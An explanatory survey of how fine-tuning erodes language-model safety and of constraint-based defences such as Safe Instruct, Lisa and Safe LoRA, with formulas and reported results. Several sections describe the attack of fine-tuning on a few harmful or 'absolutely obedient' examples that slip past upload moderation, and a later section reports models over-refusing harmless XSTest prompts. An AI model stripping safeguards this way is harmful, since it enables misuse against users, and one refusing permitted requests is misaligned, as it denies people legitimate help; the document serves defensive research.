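# Constraints that protect safety during fine-tuning, the outside supervision they need, and why they are hard to scale

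## Why fine-tuning weakens safety, and what a constraint does

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task, such as answering a bank's customers or solving school maths problems. It can also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes even when every example in the new data is harmless. Some remedies explicitly limit what the training can change. To set such a limit, someone has to specify what counts as safe. Maths problems don't contain that information, so it has to come from outside the fine-tuning data.

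Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. They then train it on examples of good answers and on human preferences between answers, until it becomes an aligned model, which helps with harmless requests and refuses harmful ones. The same weights (the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour) produce its refusals, its grammar and its arithmetic, with no separate mechanism for safety.

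### What fine-tuning changes, and who runs it

Fine-tuning goes on adjusting those weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective for $m$ examples, each with standing instructions $s_i$, a user's message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

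Here $\theta$ is the weights of the aligned model and $\Delta\theta$ is the change fine-tuning makes to them. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the target answers, and it has no term for refusal. It therefore doesn't penalize a change that improves answers about mortgages but also makes the model more likely to explain card fraud.

Most practitioners with modest hardware don't touch all the weights. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

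$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. If $W$ is square with 4,096 rows, it has about 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 16 have about 131,000 in total. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning under 1% of the parameters often brings large gains on the task. LoRA restricts the rank of the change but not its size or direction, so it is not a safety constraint by itself.

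The party that runs the training often did not write the data. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning-as-a-service, in which a customer uploads a dataset and the provider trains its own aligned model on it, then hosts the result. The customer never sees the weights, but a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, points out that this arrangement still brings the risks of a closed model closer to those of an open one. Some share $p$ of the uploaded examples, called the poison ratio, may be harmful. The customer may have planted these examples or, more commonly according to the survey, collected them without noticing.

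Providers check fine-tuning jobs for harm. On Azure, for example, Microsoft fails a training job if its filters find harmful content above a set severity, and it tests the finished model for harmful responses before deployment. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the best known, is closing. OpenAI began to restrict self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and new jobs will end for the remaining customers on January 6, 2027, according to the timetable in its *Deprecations*. Fine-tuning will continue elsewhere, since anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. But a constraint can't stop an attacker who has the weights, because the attacker can leave it out. Most work on constraints assumes a well-meaning provider who controls the training.

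### How researchers measure the damage

Studies in this area often report two measures. The harmful score is the share of test prompts whose response a classifier marks as harmful. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests the model complies with. Lower is safer for both. The two can disagree, although researchers sometimes treat them as interchangeable. For example, a model can answer a dangerous question with warnings and general facts, which fails a test for refusal but may pass a test for harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the same fine-tuned models both ways and found that the two measures did not agree.

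Papers also use different names for their measures. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each response from 1 to 5. They call the average grade the "harmfulness score" and the share of responses graded 5 the "harmfulness rate". The harmful score as defined here resembles their harmfulness rate, not their harmfulness score.

Small differences between these scores may be unreliable. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, fine-tuned without any defence on sets of 1,000 examples and got a harmful score of 15.1 with clean data, 21.0 at a poison ratio of 5% and 27.6 at 10%. The score fell to 25.8 at 15%, probably because of noise rather than improved safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used 150 fine-tuned checkpoints (saved states of a model) to test whether safety scores repeat across random seeds and training lengths. Changing only the randomness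 of the model's sampling shifted the scores substantially.

### From ten examples in 2023 to the measurements of 2026

Most of this work began with a result on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi and colleagues uploaded ten harmful requests with harmful answers through OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning interface, trained for five passes over the data, and paid less than $0.20. The harmfulness rate on their 330 test requests rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, ten examples raised the rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty raised it to 80.3%. The ten-example run on Llama took five gradient steps (adjustments of the weights).

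Screening the uploads would not have been enough. None of the 100 examples in the researchers' largest attack triggered the moderation that OpenAI then ran on training data. The researchers also wrote ten examples with no toxic content, in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out harmless instructions. Every filter they tried, including GPT-4, let these examples through, yet training on them for ten passes raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%.

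Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety, and this finding matters most for ordinary users. After one pass over Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With Dolly, a similar set, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% on Alpaca. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety further.

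Fine-tuning on harmful data still weakens safety in newer models, according to the results published so far. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) trained five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples for 20 passes. Attack success rates started between 0.3% and 8.7% and rose to between 96% and 97% for all five models.

Fine-tuning on harmless data has more mixed effects on safety than the 2023 result suggests. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,000 Dolly examples. Its safety score (from a reward model; higher is safer) fell from about 5.0 to below 1.0. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the same model on maths, science and reading tasks with checkable answers, and both it and Llama-3.1-8B ended about as safe as they began. Of their four models, only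 the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, became less safe on average, while Qwen3-4B became safer. Safety generally dipped during the first two passes through the data and recovered later.

The data are the most likely reason for the disagreement, though the two groups also scored safety differently. Dolly is a long series of examples in which the right response to a request is to do what it asks. That fits the finding in *DataShield* (2026) that after harmless fine-tuning, harmful and harmless prompts remain clearly separable in the model's internal activations, but the model becomes more likely to comply. On this account, the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests but acts on the distinction less. Dolly also weakens safety in larger models. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), one pass over Dolly at a fairly high learning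 rate substantially raised the harmfulness of Qwen2.5-32B, to 0.224 on the benchmark's scale.

Some of the apparent safety damage in these experiments is also a loss of the ability to write sentences, which automated judges mislabel as unsafe behavior. Models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a dangerous request with a single letter, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, marked many of those letters as unsafe.

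Published fine-tunes show the same spread. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B and found that they were on average 4.9 points less safe than the aligned original. But one of the eight is the raw model from before alignment, and without it the mean loss is about 3.1 points. Some of the others had their safety removed on purpose. Fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B showed no average safety loss. In medicine, *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports one fine-tune whose rate of unsafe responses was 59.6 points higher than its starting model's.

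Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always weaken safety. The risk depends on the data, the model and the settings, and a provider can't easily tell in advance which jobs will go wrong. All the 2026 measurements here come from open models of at most 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest systems now in use.

### The constrained problem

Wang and colleagues also measured how far harmless training moved a model's weights along a "danger direction", the displacement that training on harmful examples produces. The drift kept growing, and it reached most of its eventual size while the safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The score then collapsed, even though the drift had slowed. If this pattern holds widely, a model can drift some way with little loss of safety and then fail rather suddenly, which is a decent argument for limiting the drift.

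In general form the limit reads:

$$\min_{\theta} L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

The task loss $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss from above. The safety loss $L_{\text{safe}}$ measures how unsafe the model has become, for instance by how little probability it gives to refusals on a set of harmful prompts. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the most damage to safety the provider will accept. Nobody solves this problem exactly for a network with billions of weights, so in practice the constraint takes one of three forms.

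A bound limits a measurable quantity, such as the length of $\Delta\theta$, by scaling back any step that would exceed the limit. The limit is guaranteed, but only for that quantity. For example, two updates of equal length can have very different effects on refusals.

A penalty adds the safety loss to the training objective, as $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{safe}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the safety loss. This is easy to implement, but it doesn't rule out violations, because training can still accept a higher safety loss if that lowers the task loss enough. Goel and colleagues object that a fixed $\lambda$ treats every example alike, so a weak penalty fails against harmful data and a strong one interferes with learning from harmless data.

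A projection edits the update itself. Let $g$ be the gradient of the task loss and $s$ the gradient of the safety loss. A small training step against $g$ raises the safety loss when $g \cdot s$ is negative, and in that case the method substitutes

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s$$

With $s = (1, 0)$ and $g = (-3, 4)$, the dot product is $-3$ and the corrected gradient is $(0, 4)$. The correction removes the part of the gradient that would have hurt safety and keeps the rest. It is exact only for very small steps, and it is only as good as the examples used to compute $s$.

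Many methods use a stand-in for $L_{\text{safe}}$: the distance between the model's output probabilities and those of a reference model, a frozen copy of the aligned model. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

with $P$ for the model in training and $Q$ for the reference. Suppose that, after a harmful request, the first token can only be "Sorry" or "Sure". The reference gives them 0.9 and 0.1. If fine-tuning has moved the model to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1)$, which is about 0.51. A slight move to 0.85 and 0.15 gives about 0.012. A shift eight times as large thus costs some forty times as much, and a KL penalty forgives small drift while it punishes big swings.

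The formula doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so it also penalizes a model for learning a better way to open an answer about mortgages. The method's effect therefore depends heavily on which prompts it computes the divergence on, and somebody has to choose them.

### Where the safety information comes from

External supervision, as the term is used here, covers any information about what is safe that comes from outside the task data and the ordinary training loss. It takes five main forms:

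- Safety examples: harmful prompts paired with refusals or other safe answers. Huang and colleagues note that most defences assume the provider holds such a set, and a second one that pairs harmful prompts with harmful answers.
- Reference weights: the aligned model itself, sometimes together with its unaligned predecessor. The difference between the two gives a rough direction for "more aligned".
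- A guard model: a separate classifier that judges whether a prompt or a response is harmful.
- Human labels: people's verdicts on particular prompts and responses. Guard models usually learn from these, so the labels are often present at one remove.
- A teacher model: a stronger model that writes the safe answers or the reasoning for the model in training to copy.

The definition is deliberately broad and open to dispute. Safe LoRA, a method that projects a LoRA update onto the difference between aligned and unaligned weights, needs no examples, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe it as data-free. But it still needs an aligned model, which had to go through safety training. The main dispute is over how much outside supervision is needed. If a fine-tuned model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, a small amount might be enough to restore its refusals, and some recent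 experiments report recovery from a handful of examples.

### Before, during and after fine-tuning

A provider can intervene at three points. Before fine-tuning, it can harden the aligned model so that later training does less damage. During fine-tuning, it can constrain the updates or keep suspect examples out of them. Afterwards, it can repair the finished model. (Huang and colleagues add a still earlier option, the removal of harmful text from the pre-training data.)

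Hardening is attractive because the provider only has to do it once, but the evidence that it works under heavy attack is weak. In a test by Goel and colleagues with 300 harmful examples, models hardened with a method called Vaccine still complied with 86% to 89% of harmful requests. With their own method, which adapts a KL penalty during training, the rate was 1.7% to 9.1%. The size of this gap may not carry over to milder cases, because the data were entirely harmful and Goel and colleagues were testing their own method.

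Repairing a model after fine-tuning suits an organisation that downloads the model and can't control how it was trained. Han and Takahashi extract a "safety direction" from the original aligned model and add it to its fine-tuned versions as a small patch, with no further training. On their set of Llama models, this raised safety by about 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it. A provider could also repeat all the safety training after each fine-tuning job. Huang and colleagues say providers usually don't because this is expensive and could undo what the customer paid for.

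The line between methods that act during fine-tuning and methods that repair the model afterward is loose. Safe LoRA trains normally and applies its projection at the end. Liu and colleagues classify it as repair, while Han and Takahashi group it with methods that act during fine-tuning. Both kinds of method need outside information about safety, so changing when a method acts doesn't remove the need to supply that information.

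### What "scale" can mean

People who doubt that constrained fine-tuning can scale may have any of five concerns, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

The most obvious obstacle to scaling is the number of fine-tuning jobs. A provider with thousands of customers needs a method that costs little per job and doesn't have to be tuned by hand for each dataset. Reusing one safety dataset for every customer helps, as long as the same examples protect a legal assistant and a chemistry tutor equally well.

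Constraints that use a reference model are also harder to scale to larger models. The reference model takes up memory and must process text alongside the model being trained, and the memory and compute required both grow with model size. Comparisons across different model families can't show whether larger models need more protection or less.

The third concern is which kinds of harm the safety data covers. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data, safety fell consistently more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories. A safety set with few examples of fraud may leave fraud unprotected. Narrow training can also produce misbehaviour that no list of harmful requests covers, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

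A fourth meaning of scale is the number of languages. Refusals learned and tested in English may not carry over to Bengali, and a safety set written only in English may not protect refusals in Bengali.

The last meaning is the hardest to test. Every form of supervision above relies on a person or model that can recognise a harmful answer. Goel and colleagues used a judge with about 20 billion parameters to supervise models with 3 to 8 billion, and its ratings closely matched human ratings. If the supervised model is more capable than any available judge, the judge may miss what is wrong with an answer, and the constraint would then enforce the judge's mistakes.

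## Adding safety examples and pulling the weights back

Task data usually contain no refusals, so the simplest way to preserve a model's refusals is to add some. Safe Instruct mixes safety examples into the task data. Lisa, published the following year, alternates between training on safety data and training on task data, and pulls the weights back towards their values at the last switch. Researchers still use both methods as baselines, and both require someone to supply harmful prompts with safe answers.

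### Mixing in a few hundred refusals

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) built a set of safety examples for *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* because no suitable public one existed. They randomly sampled 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-teaming prompts, which people wrote to provoke harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn each question into an instruction and write a safe response, usually a refusal, and then reviewed the responses by hand.

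They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained three models with LoRA for four passes over the data. The loss treats every example alike, so the number of safety examples sets the strength of the penalty. With 500 safety examples, they make up about 2.4% of the data.

In a manual check, the model trained on Alpaca alone gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 safety examples began to reduce harmfulness, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. General ability barely changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes/no reading questions, LLaMA 7B scored 77.2% without safety data and 77.1% with 2,000 safety examples.

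These were raw pre-trained models with no existing refusals to protect, so the experiment shows that a few hundred examples can teach refusal during instruction training. Protecting refusals that a model already has is a slightly different task and probably takes fewer examples. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned both the raw and the aligned version of Llama 3 on Alpaca with 100 random examples from the same safety set. On a harm scale from 0 to 4, the raw model ended at 1.80 and the aligned one at 0.83.

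The form of the safety examples also matters. When Bianchi and colleagues trained models on the original questions instead of the rewritten instructions, the models complied more often with harmful instructions. A model that learns to refuse a question about how to break into a house may still comply when told to write a guide to breaking into one. The researchers didn't test jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) or whether larger models need more safety examples.

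### Which safety examples help most

A provider might get the same protection from fewer examples by choosing them well. To test this, Pham and colleagues used a classifier called WildGuard to sort the safety set into four types, by whether the instruction was harmful and whether the response was a refusal. They then added 50 examples of one type at a time to 20,000 Alpaca instructions. Refusals of harmful instructions reduced harm the most.

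Their most reliable recipe uses only these refusals and draws them evenly from categories of harm assigned by a language model. The table compares this recipe with random selection on Llama 2 7B. The harm grade is the mean on the scale from 0 to 4, and the attack success rate is for disguised attacks in the SALAD-Bench benchmark.

| Safety examples added | Harm grade, random | Harm grade, spread refusals | Attack success, random | Attack success, spread refusals |
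|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | – | about 58% | – |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Selection helps, but quantity matters more in this range. Interpolating between the rows suggests that 150 chosen examples did about as much as 205 random ones. By 500 examples, the difference is within the reported margins of error. Selection is therefore worthwhile mainly for a provider who can use only one or two hundred examples.

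The paper overstates its main result when it claims a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% extra data. The reduction matches a run with 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000, not 0.05%. That run also used a different selection rule, based on similarity to labelled examples of each kind of harm. The rule gave a grade of 1.39 with 100 examples but a worse grade of 1.44 with 150, so the 41% is probably partly due to luck.

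Pham and colleagues also say that good safety data is expensive and often depends on manual work, but in one experiment they made safety data with GPT-4o mini for about $0.70 in around five hours. They took about 3,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset of labelled questions and answers, and had the model replace the answers with refusals. Training on these refusals lowered attack success more than training on randomly chosen safe answers from the same dataset.

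The $0.70 covers only the last step, since other people had already collected the prompts, labelled the answers and aligned GPT-4o mini. But for ordinary kinds of harm, that earlier work is public, and the cost of writing refusals is hardly an obstacle. A specialised field such as medicine may be different, because someone would first have to decide which requests are harmful.

### When the model refuses too much

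Adding more safety examples eventually makes a model refuse harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues measured this with 50 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds, that are worded like harmful ones. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave over-cautious responses to more than half of the prompts. Its scores on standard benchmarks hadn't changed, so a provider who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

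Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their data contained too few harmless prompts that look harmful, so the model learned to react to words like "kill". Pham and colleagues sorted the same safety set and found that some of its refusals respond to harmless requests, which suggests a second cause. For example, the response to an instruction to research the laws about store robberies in Kentucky is a lecture on why robbery is wrong. But over-refusal still rose with the number of examples even when Pham and colleagues used only refusals of harmful instructions.

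Together with the table, this supports stopping at a few hundred examples. On Llama 2 7B, the second 500 random examples lowered the harm grade by only 0.07, and over-refusal kept growing.

### Lisa: alternate, then hold the weights near the last checkpoint

Safe Instruct shuffles safety and task data together. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, the group that also wrote the survey of defences, keep them apart. They want weights $w$ that do well on both:

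$$\min_w f(w) + h(w)$$

Here $f$ is the loss on the safety data and $h$ is the loss on the customer's data. Their first version alternated between 500 steps on the safety data and 500 on the customer's data. With 10% harmful examples in the customer's data, this lowered the harmful score from 51.6 to 46.0. But half of the training steps then used safety data. When they cut the safety phase to 100 steps in every 1,000, the score rose to 48.4.

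Huang and colleagues blame what they call excess drift. During a long task phase the weights travel far from where the safety phase left them, and a short safety phase can't bring them back. Their remedy is a proximal term, a penalty on the squared distance from the checkpoint at which the last phase ended. One cycle has two phases:

$$\tilde{w}_{t+1} = \arg\min_w f(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2$$

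$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w h(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - \tilde{w}_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

Each cycle starts from $w_t$, the weights at the end of the previous task phase. Training takes 100 steps on safety examples, with a penalty for moving away from $w_t$, and saves the result as $\tilde{w}_{t+1}$. It then takes 900 steps on the customer's data, with a penalty for moving away from $\tilde{w}_{t+1}$. In each phase, the penalty pulls the weights back with a strength of $\rho$ times their distance from where the phase started, so the pull is weak at first and grows as the weights drift. In practice, neither phase fully minimizes its objective.

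A model with a single weight shows the effect. Suppose the safety loss is $\frac{1}{2}w^2$, which is lowest at 0, and the task loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w-4)^2$, which is lowest at 4, so that their sum is lowest at 2. Without a proximal term, and with each phase run to its minimum, the weight jumps between 0 and 4. Training ends with a task phase, so the customer gets a model with a weight of 4, as if the safety phases had never run. With $\rho = 1$ and a start at 0, the first task phase stops at 2, the next safety phase at 1 and the next task phase at 2.5. The weight eventually alternates between about 1.3 and 2.7. With $\rho = 10$, it alternates between about 1.9 and 2.1.

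Huang and colleagues also prove that the alternation converges if $\rho$ exceeds a constant $L$, which bounds how fast the gradients can change, and if the shape of the loss meets some technical assumptions. The theorem doesn't cover how safe the resulting model is, and $L$ is hard to know for a large network, so it supports using a proximal term more than any particular value of $\rho$.

In the main experiment, they aligned a raw Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safe BeaverTails examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 5,000 examples, mostly from SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Lisa used the same 10,000 safety examples, with $\rho = 1$. The table gives harmful scores at different poison ratios.

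| Method | Clean data | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Mean task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.6 | 49.1 | 51.6 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 95.3% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 33.8 | 42.0 | 43.9 | 47.4 | 49.3 | 95.3% |
| Alternation only (100/900 steps) | 34.3 | 46.0 | 49.0 | 50.7 | 50.6 | 95.2% |
| Proximal term only | 31.4 | 31.6 | 32.3 | 32.9 | 34.1 | 87.0% |
| Lisa | 34.9 | 36.6 | 40.2 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 94.8% |

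Lisa beats mixing at every poison ratio above zero, although the mixing baseline used only 1,000 safety examples. On clean data, Lisa does no better than plain fine-tuning, but there was almost no added harm to prevent because the aligned model already had a harmful score of about 34 before fine-tuning. The experiment therefore tests Lisa against harmful data but provides little evidence about harmless data that weaken safety.

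The proximal term alone, which uses the aligned weights but no safety examples, gave the lowest harmful scores. Adding safety examples raised task accuracy by about eight points. They seem to let the model move far enough from the aligned weights to learn the task while losing only part of the safety that the proximal term protects.

Lisa reduced accuracy more on harder tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it lowered Llama-2-7B's harmful score from 52.3 to 36.8 and its accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9%. The loss isn't consistent across models, however, since Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 24.3% to 28.0%.

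Lisa can also work alongside a filter. In a separate test with poison ratios from 10% to 100%, Huang and colleagues used a moderation model to remove suspect examples before plain fine-tuning. The average harmful score was 39.1, slightly better than Lisa's 39.9 without a filter. Combining the two lowered the score to 34.2. The filter had an advantage because the same moderation model graded the final responses.

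Lisa took 8.3% more time than plain fine-tuning and used about 3 gigabytes more memory. Huang and colleagues consider the extra computation its main weakness, because a provider must repeat it for every job. They would prefer to harden the model once, but they think that is more difficult to achieve.

### What the theory guarantees

Safe Instruct limits the loss on safety data, and the proximal term limits how far the weights move. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) analyse these two constraints separately in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. They measure the damage to safety by the safety gap $G_s$, which is the fine-tuned model's loss on the original alignment data minus the lowest possible loss on that data. The capability gap $G_f$ is the same quantity for the task data.

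With a loss constraint, the fine-tuner often can't get the original alignment data, because the developer never released them. It uses proxy safety data instead and adds their loss to the task loss with weight $\lambda$. Let $D_s$ and $\hat{D}$ be the distributions of prompts in the original and proxy data, and $\mu_s$ and $\hat{\mu}$ the distributions of answers. For any model that minimizes the combined loss,

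$$G_s = O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\right) + O\!\left(\lVert \hat{D} - D_s \rVert_{TV}\right) + O\!\left(\mathbb{E}\lVert \mu_s - \hat{\mu}\rVert_{TV}\right) + O\!\left(\mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}(\mu_s \parallel \hat{\mu})\right)$$

The subscript $TV$ stands for total variation, a distance between distributions that is zero when they are identical. Only the first term shrinks as the penalty grows. The second term depends on how far the proxy prompts differ from the originals, and the last two depend on how far the answers differ. If the proxy data are wrong, the guarantee stays loose however strong the penalty is.

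The cost in capability has its own bound:

$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x} \hat{D}(x)\, D_{KL}(\hat{\mu}(x) \parallel \mu_f(x))$$

The sum runs over prompts that occur in both the proxy data and the task data, which Chen and colleagues call the context overlap, and $\mu_f$ is the distribution of task answers. When the two datasets give different answers to the same prompt, a stronger penalty can reduce capability more. If the datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero and the penalty doesn't reduce capability.

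That last result depends on strong assumptions. The proofs require bounded log-probabilities, which rules out answers with a probability arbitrarily close to zero. They also require a model flexible enough to produce the desired answers to every prompt. Real networks use the same weights for all prompts, so learning to answer one can change the response to another that appears in neither dataset. Over-refusal on XSTest seems to be an example.

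A parameter constraint requires $\lVert\theta - \theta_s\rVert \le \varepsilon_2$, where $\theta_s$ is the aligned model. It needs no safety data, and it guarantees

$$G_s(\theta) \le L_s\,\varepsilon_2 + G_s(\theta_s)$$

The constant $L_s$ bounds how steeply the safety loss can rise near the aligned model, and the proof assumes that it exists within the permitted radius. If the loss surface is steep, even a small radius allows a lot of damage. For capability, the theory guarantees an improvement of at least the squared length of the task gradient at $\theta_s$, divided by twice a constant that measures how sharply the task loss curves. This guarantee can hold only if the radius is large enough for the necessary step, since the model couldn't improve at all at a radius of zero.

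Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on Llama-2-7B, using Orca, a general instruction dataset with answers from GPT-4, as the alignment data. Of two proxy datasets with the same prompts, the one with GPT-4 answers preserved the original behaviour better than the one with answers from an older OpenAI model, and Orca itself did best. Fine-tuning on code, which overlaps little with Orca, caused the smallest loss of capability. The parameter constraint kept the safety gap small but limited how much the model could learn. However, Orca doesn't specifically teach refusal, so these experiments measure how well a model retains earlier instruction training. The same results are plausible for refusals, but the experiments didn't test them.

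*Lisa* tested the most favourable case under this theory, because it reused the exact data that had aligned the model. Someone who downloads an open model usually can't do that.

Safety can also suffer when the alignment data resembles the task data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* tests this with real refusals by aligning versions of Llama-2-7B on safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to a later task. After fine-tuning on that task, attack success was up to 10.33% higher for the versions aligned on similar examples. This fits the idea of context overlap, although the similarity here is between internal representations and doesn't require identical prompts.

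### Why a fixed balance can fail

All of this leaves the provider to choose how much weight safety gets. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, object that methods like Safe Instruct and Lisa fix this weight in advance:

$$\min_\theta\ \alpha L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{task}}(\theta)$$

They varied $\alpha$ on four kinds of task with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the range that worked well differed between tasks, in some cases with hardly any overlap. Writing database queries tolerated a wide range and maths only a narrow one. (Their formula and their description of the results disagree about which loss $\alpha$ favours, but the mismatch between tasks doesn't depend on that.)

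The reason lies in the gradients. With $s$ and $g$ for the gradients of the safety and task losses, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the safety loss by about

$$-\eta\left[\alpha\lVert s\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)\, g\cdot s\right]$$

With $s = (1,0)$ and $g = (-3,4)$ as before, the safety loss falls only if $\alpha$ is above 0.75. If the task gradient changes to $(-1,4)$, $\alpha$ only needs to be above 0.5, and at $(1,4)$ the task step lowers the safety loss by itself. Zhang and colleagues measured the angle between the two gradients during training and found that it kept changing and that the gradients often conflicted, even on maths and code. A fixed $\alpha$ will therefore be too weak at some steps and stricter than necessary at others.

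They also found that protection wore off with longer training. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate under Safe Instruct rose from 25.4% after five passes to 64.7% after twenty, and under Lisa from 12.0% to 55.8%. After twenty passes on harmless maths data, the rate under Safe Instruct was 13.5%, only slightly below the 14.5% under plain fine-tuning.

The criticism is slightly overstated. Even with a fixed weight, the safety examples can influence the update more when needed, since their gradient usually grows again once the model starts to fail on them. Zhang and colleagues also write Lisa's objective without its proximal term, which makes it the same as Safe Instruct's. And they ran these baselines to compare them with their own method, which computes a safety gradient at each step and removes the part of the task update that conflicts with it.

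## Limiting how weights and activations may change

Lisa's proximal term pulls the weights back whichever way they move. Other methods try to identify beforehand which movements endanger safety, and restrict only those. They identify these movements from two versions of the same model, or from the aligned model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) on a set of harmful prompts.

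### Safe LoRA: project the finished update

Developers of open models often release both the raw base model and the aligned chat model they built from it. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract the weights of one from those of the other, layer by layer:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

The difference reflects everything the developer did to turn the base model into an assistant, and safety training is only part of that. The customer's LoRA training then runs as usual and produces an update $\Delta W$ for each layer. Safe LoRA multiplies the update by a projection matrix,

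$$\hat C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

so that $\hat C\,\Delta W$ is the part of the update that lies along $V$. It replaces $\Delta W$ with this part only in layers where

$$\frac{\langle \Delta W,\ \hat C\,\Delta W\rangle}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert\,\lVert\hat C\,\Delta W\rVert} < \tau$$

The left side is the cosine similarity between the update and its projection. It is 1 when the update lies entirely along $V$ and close to 0 when it is nearly at right angles to $V$. The threshold $\tau$ therefore determines how many layers the method edits.

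Suppose a layer has just two weights. They are (1, 1) in the base model and (3, 1) in the aligned model, so $V$ is (2, 0). Fine-tuning adds (1, 4). The part of this update along $V$ is (1, 0), and its similarity to the full update is $1/\sqrt{17}$, or about 0.24. Because this is below $\tau = 0.35$, Safe LoRA keeps (1, 0) and discards (0, 4), so the final weights are (4, 1) instead of (4, 5). If the customer's task depended on the change to the second weight, the model loses what it learned there.

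The projection also ignores sign. An update of (−2, 0) would take the model back to its unaligned weights, but it lies entirely along $V$, so Safe LoRA would leave it unchanged.

The matrix inverse is slow to compute, so the main experiments use a shortcut, $C = VV^\top/\lVert V\rVert_F$, where $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the overall length of $V$. Unlike a true projection, the shortcut also multiplies the result by the length of $V$, so in the example it returns (2, 0) instead of (1, 0). If alignment changed a layer only slightly, $V$ is short and the shortcut shrinks the whole update. The exact formula leaves the update unchanged when $V$ is a square matrix of full rank, because $\hat C$ is then the identity matrix. Hsu and colleagues still report good protection with the exact formula, perhaps because of rounding errors in a nearly singular matrix.

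Shrinkage could explain Safe LoRA's most striking result. Training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate from 3.0% to 95.8%, and applying Safe LoRA to every layer brought it back to 3.0%. The score for general ability ended at 6.34, compared with 6.31 before any fine-tuning. Since both measures ended almost exactly where they started, the method may simply have removed nearly all of the training. That is fine when all the data are harmful, but it is weak evidence that the projection can separate harmful learning from useful learning.

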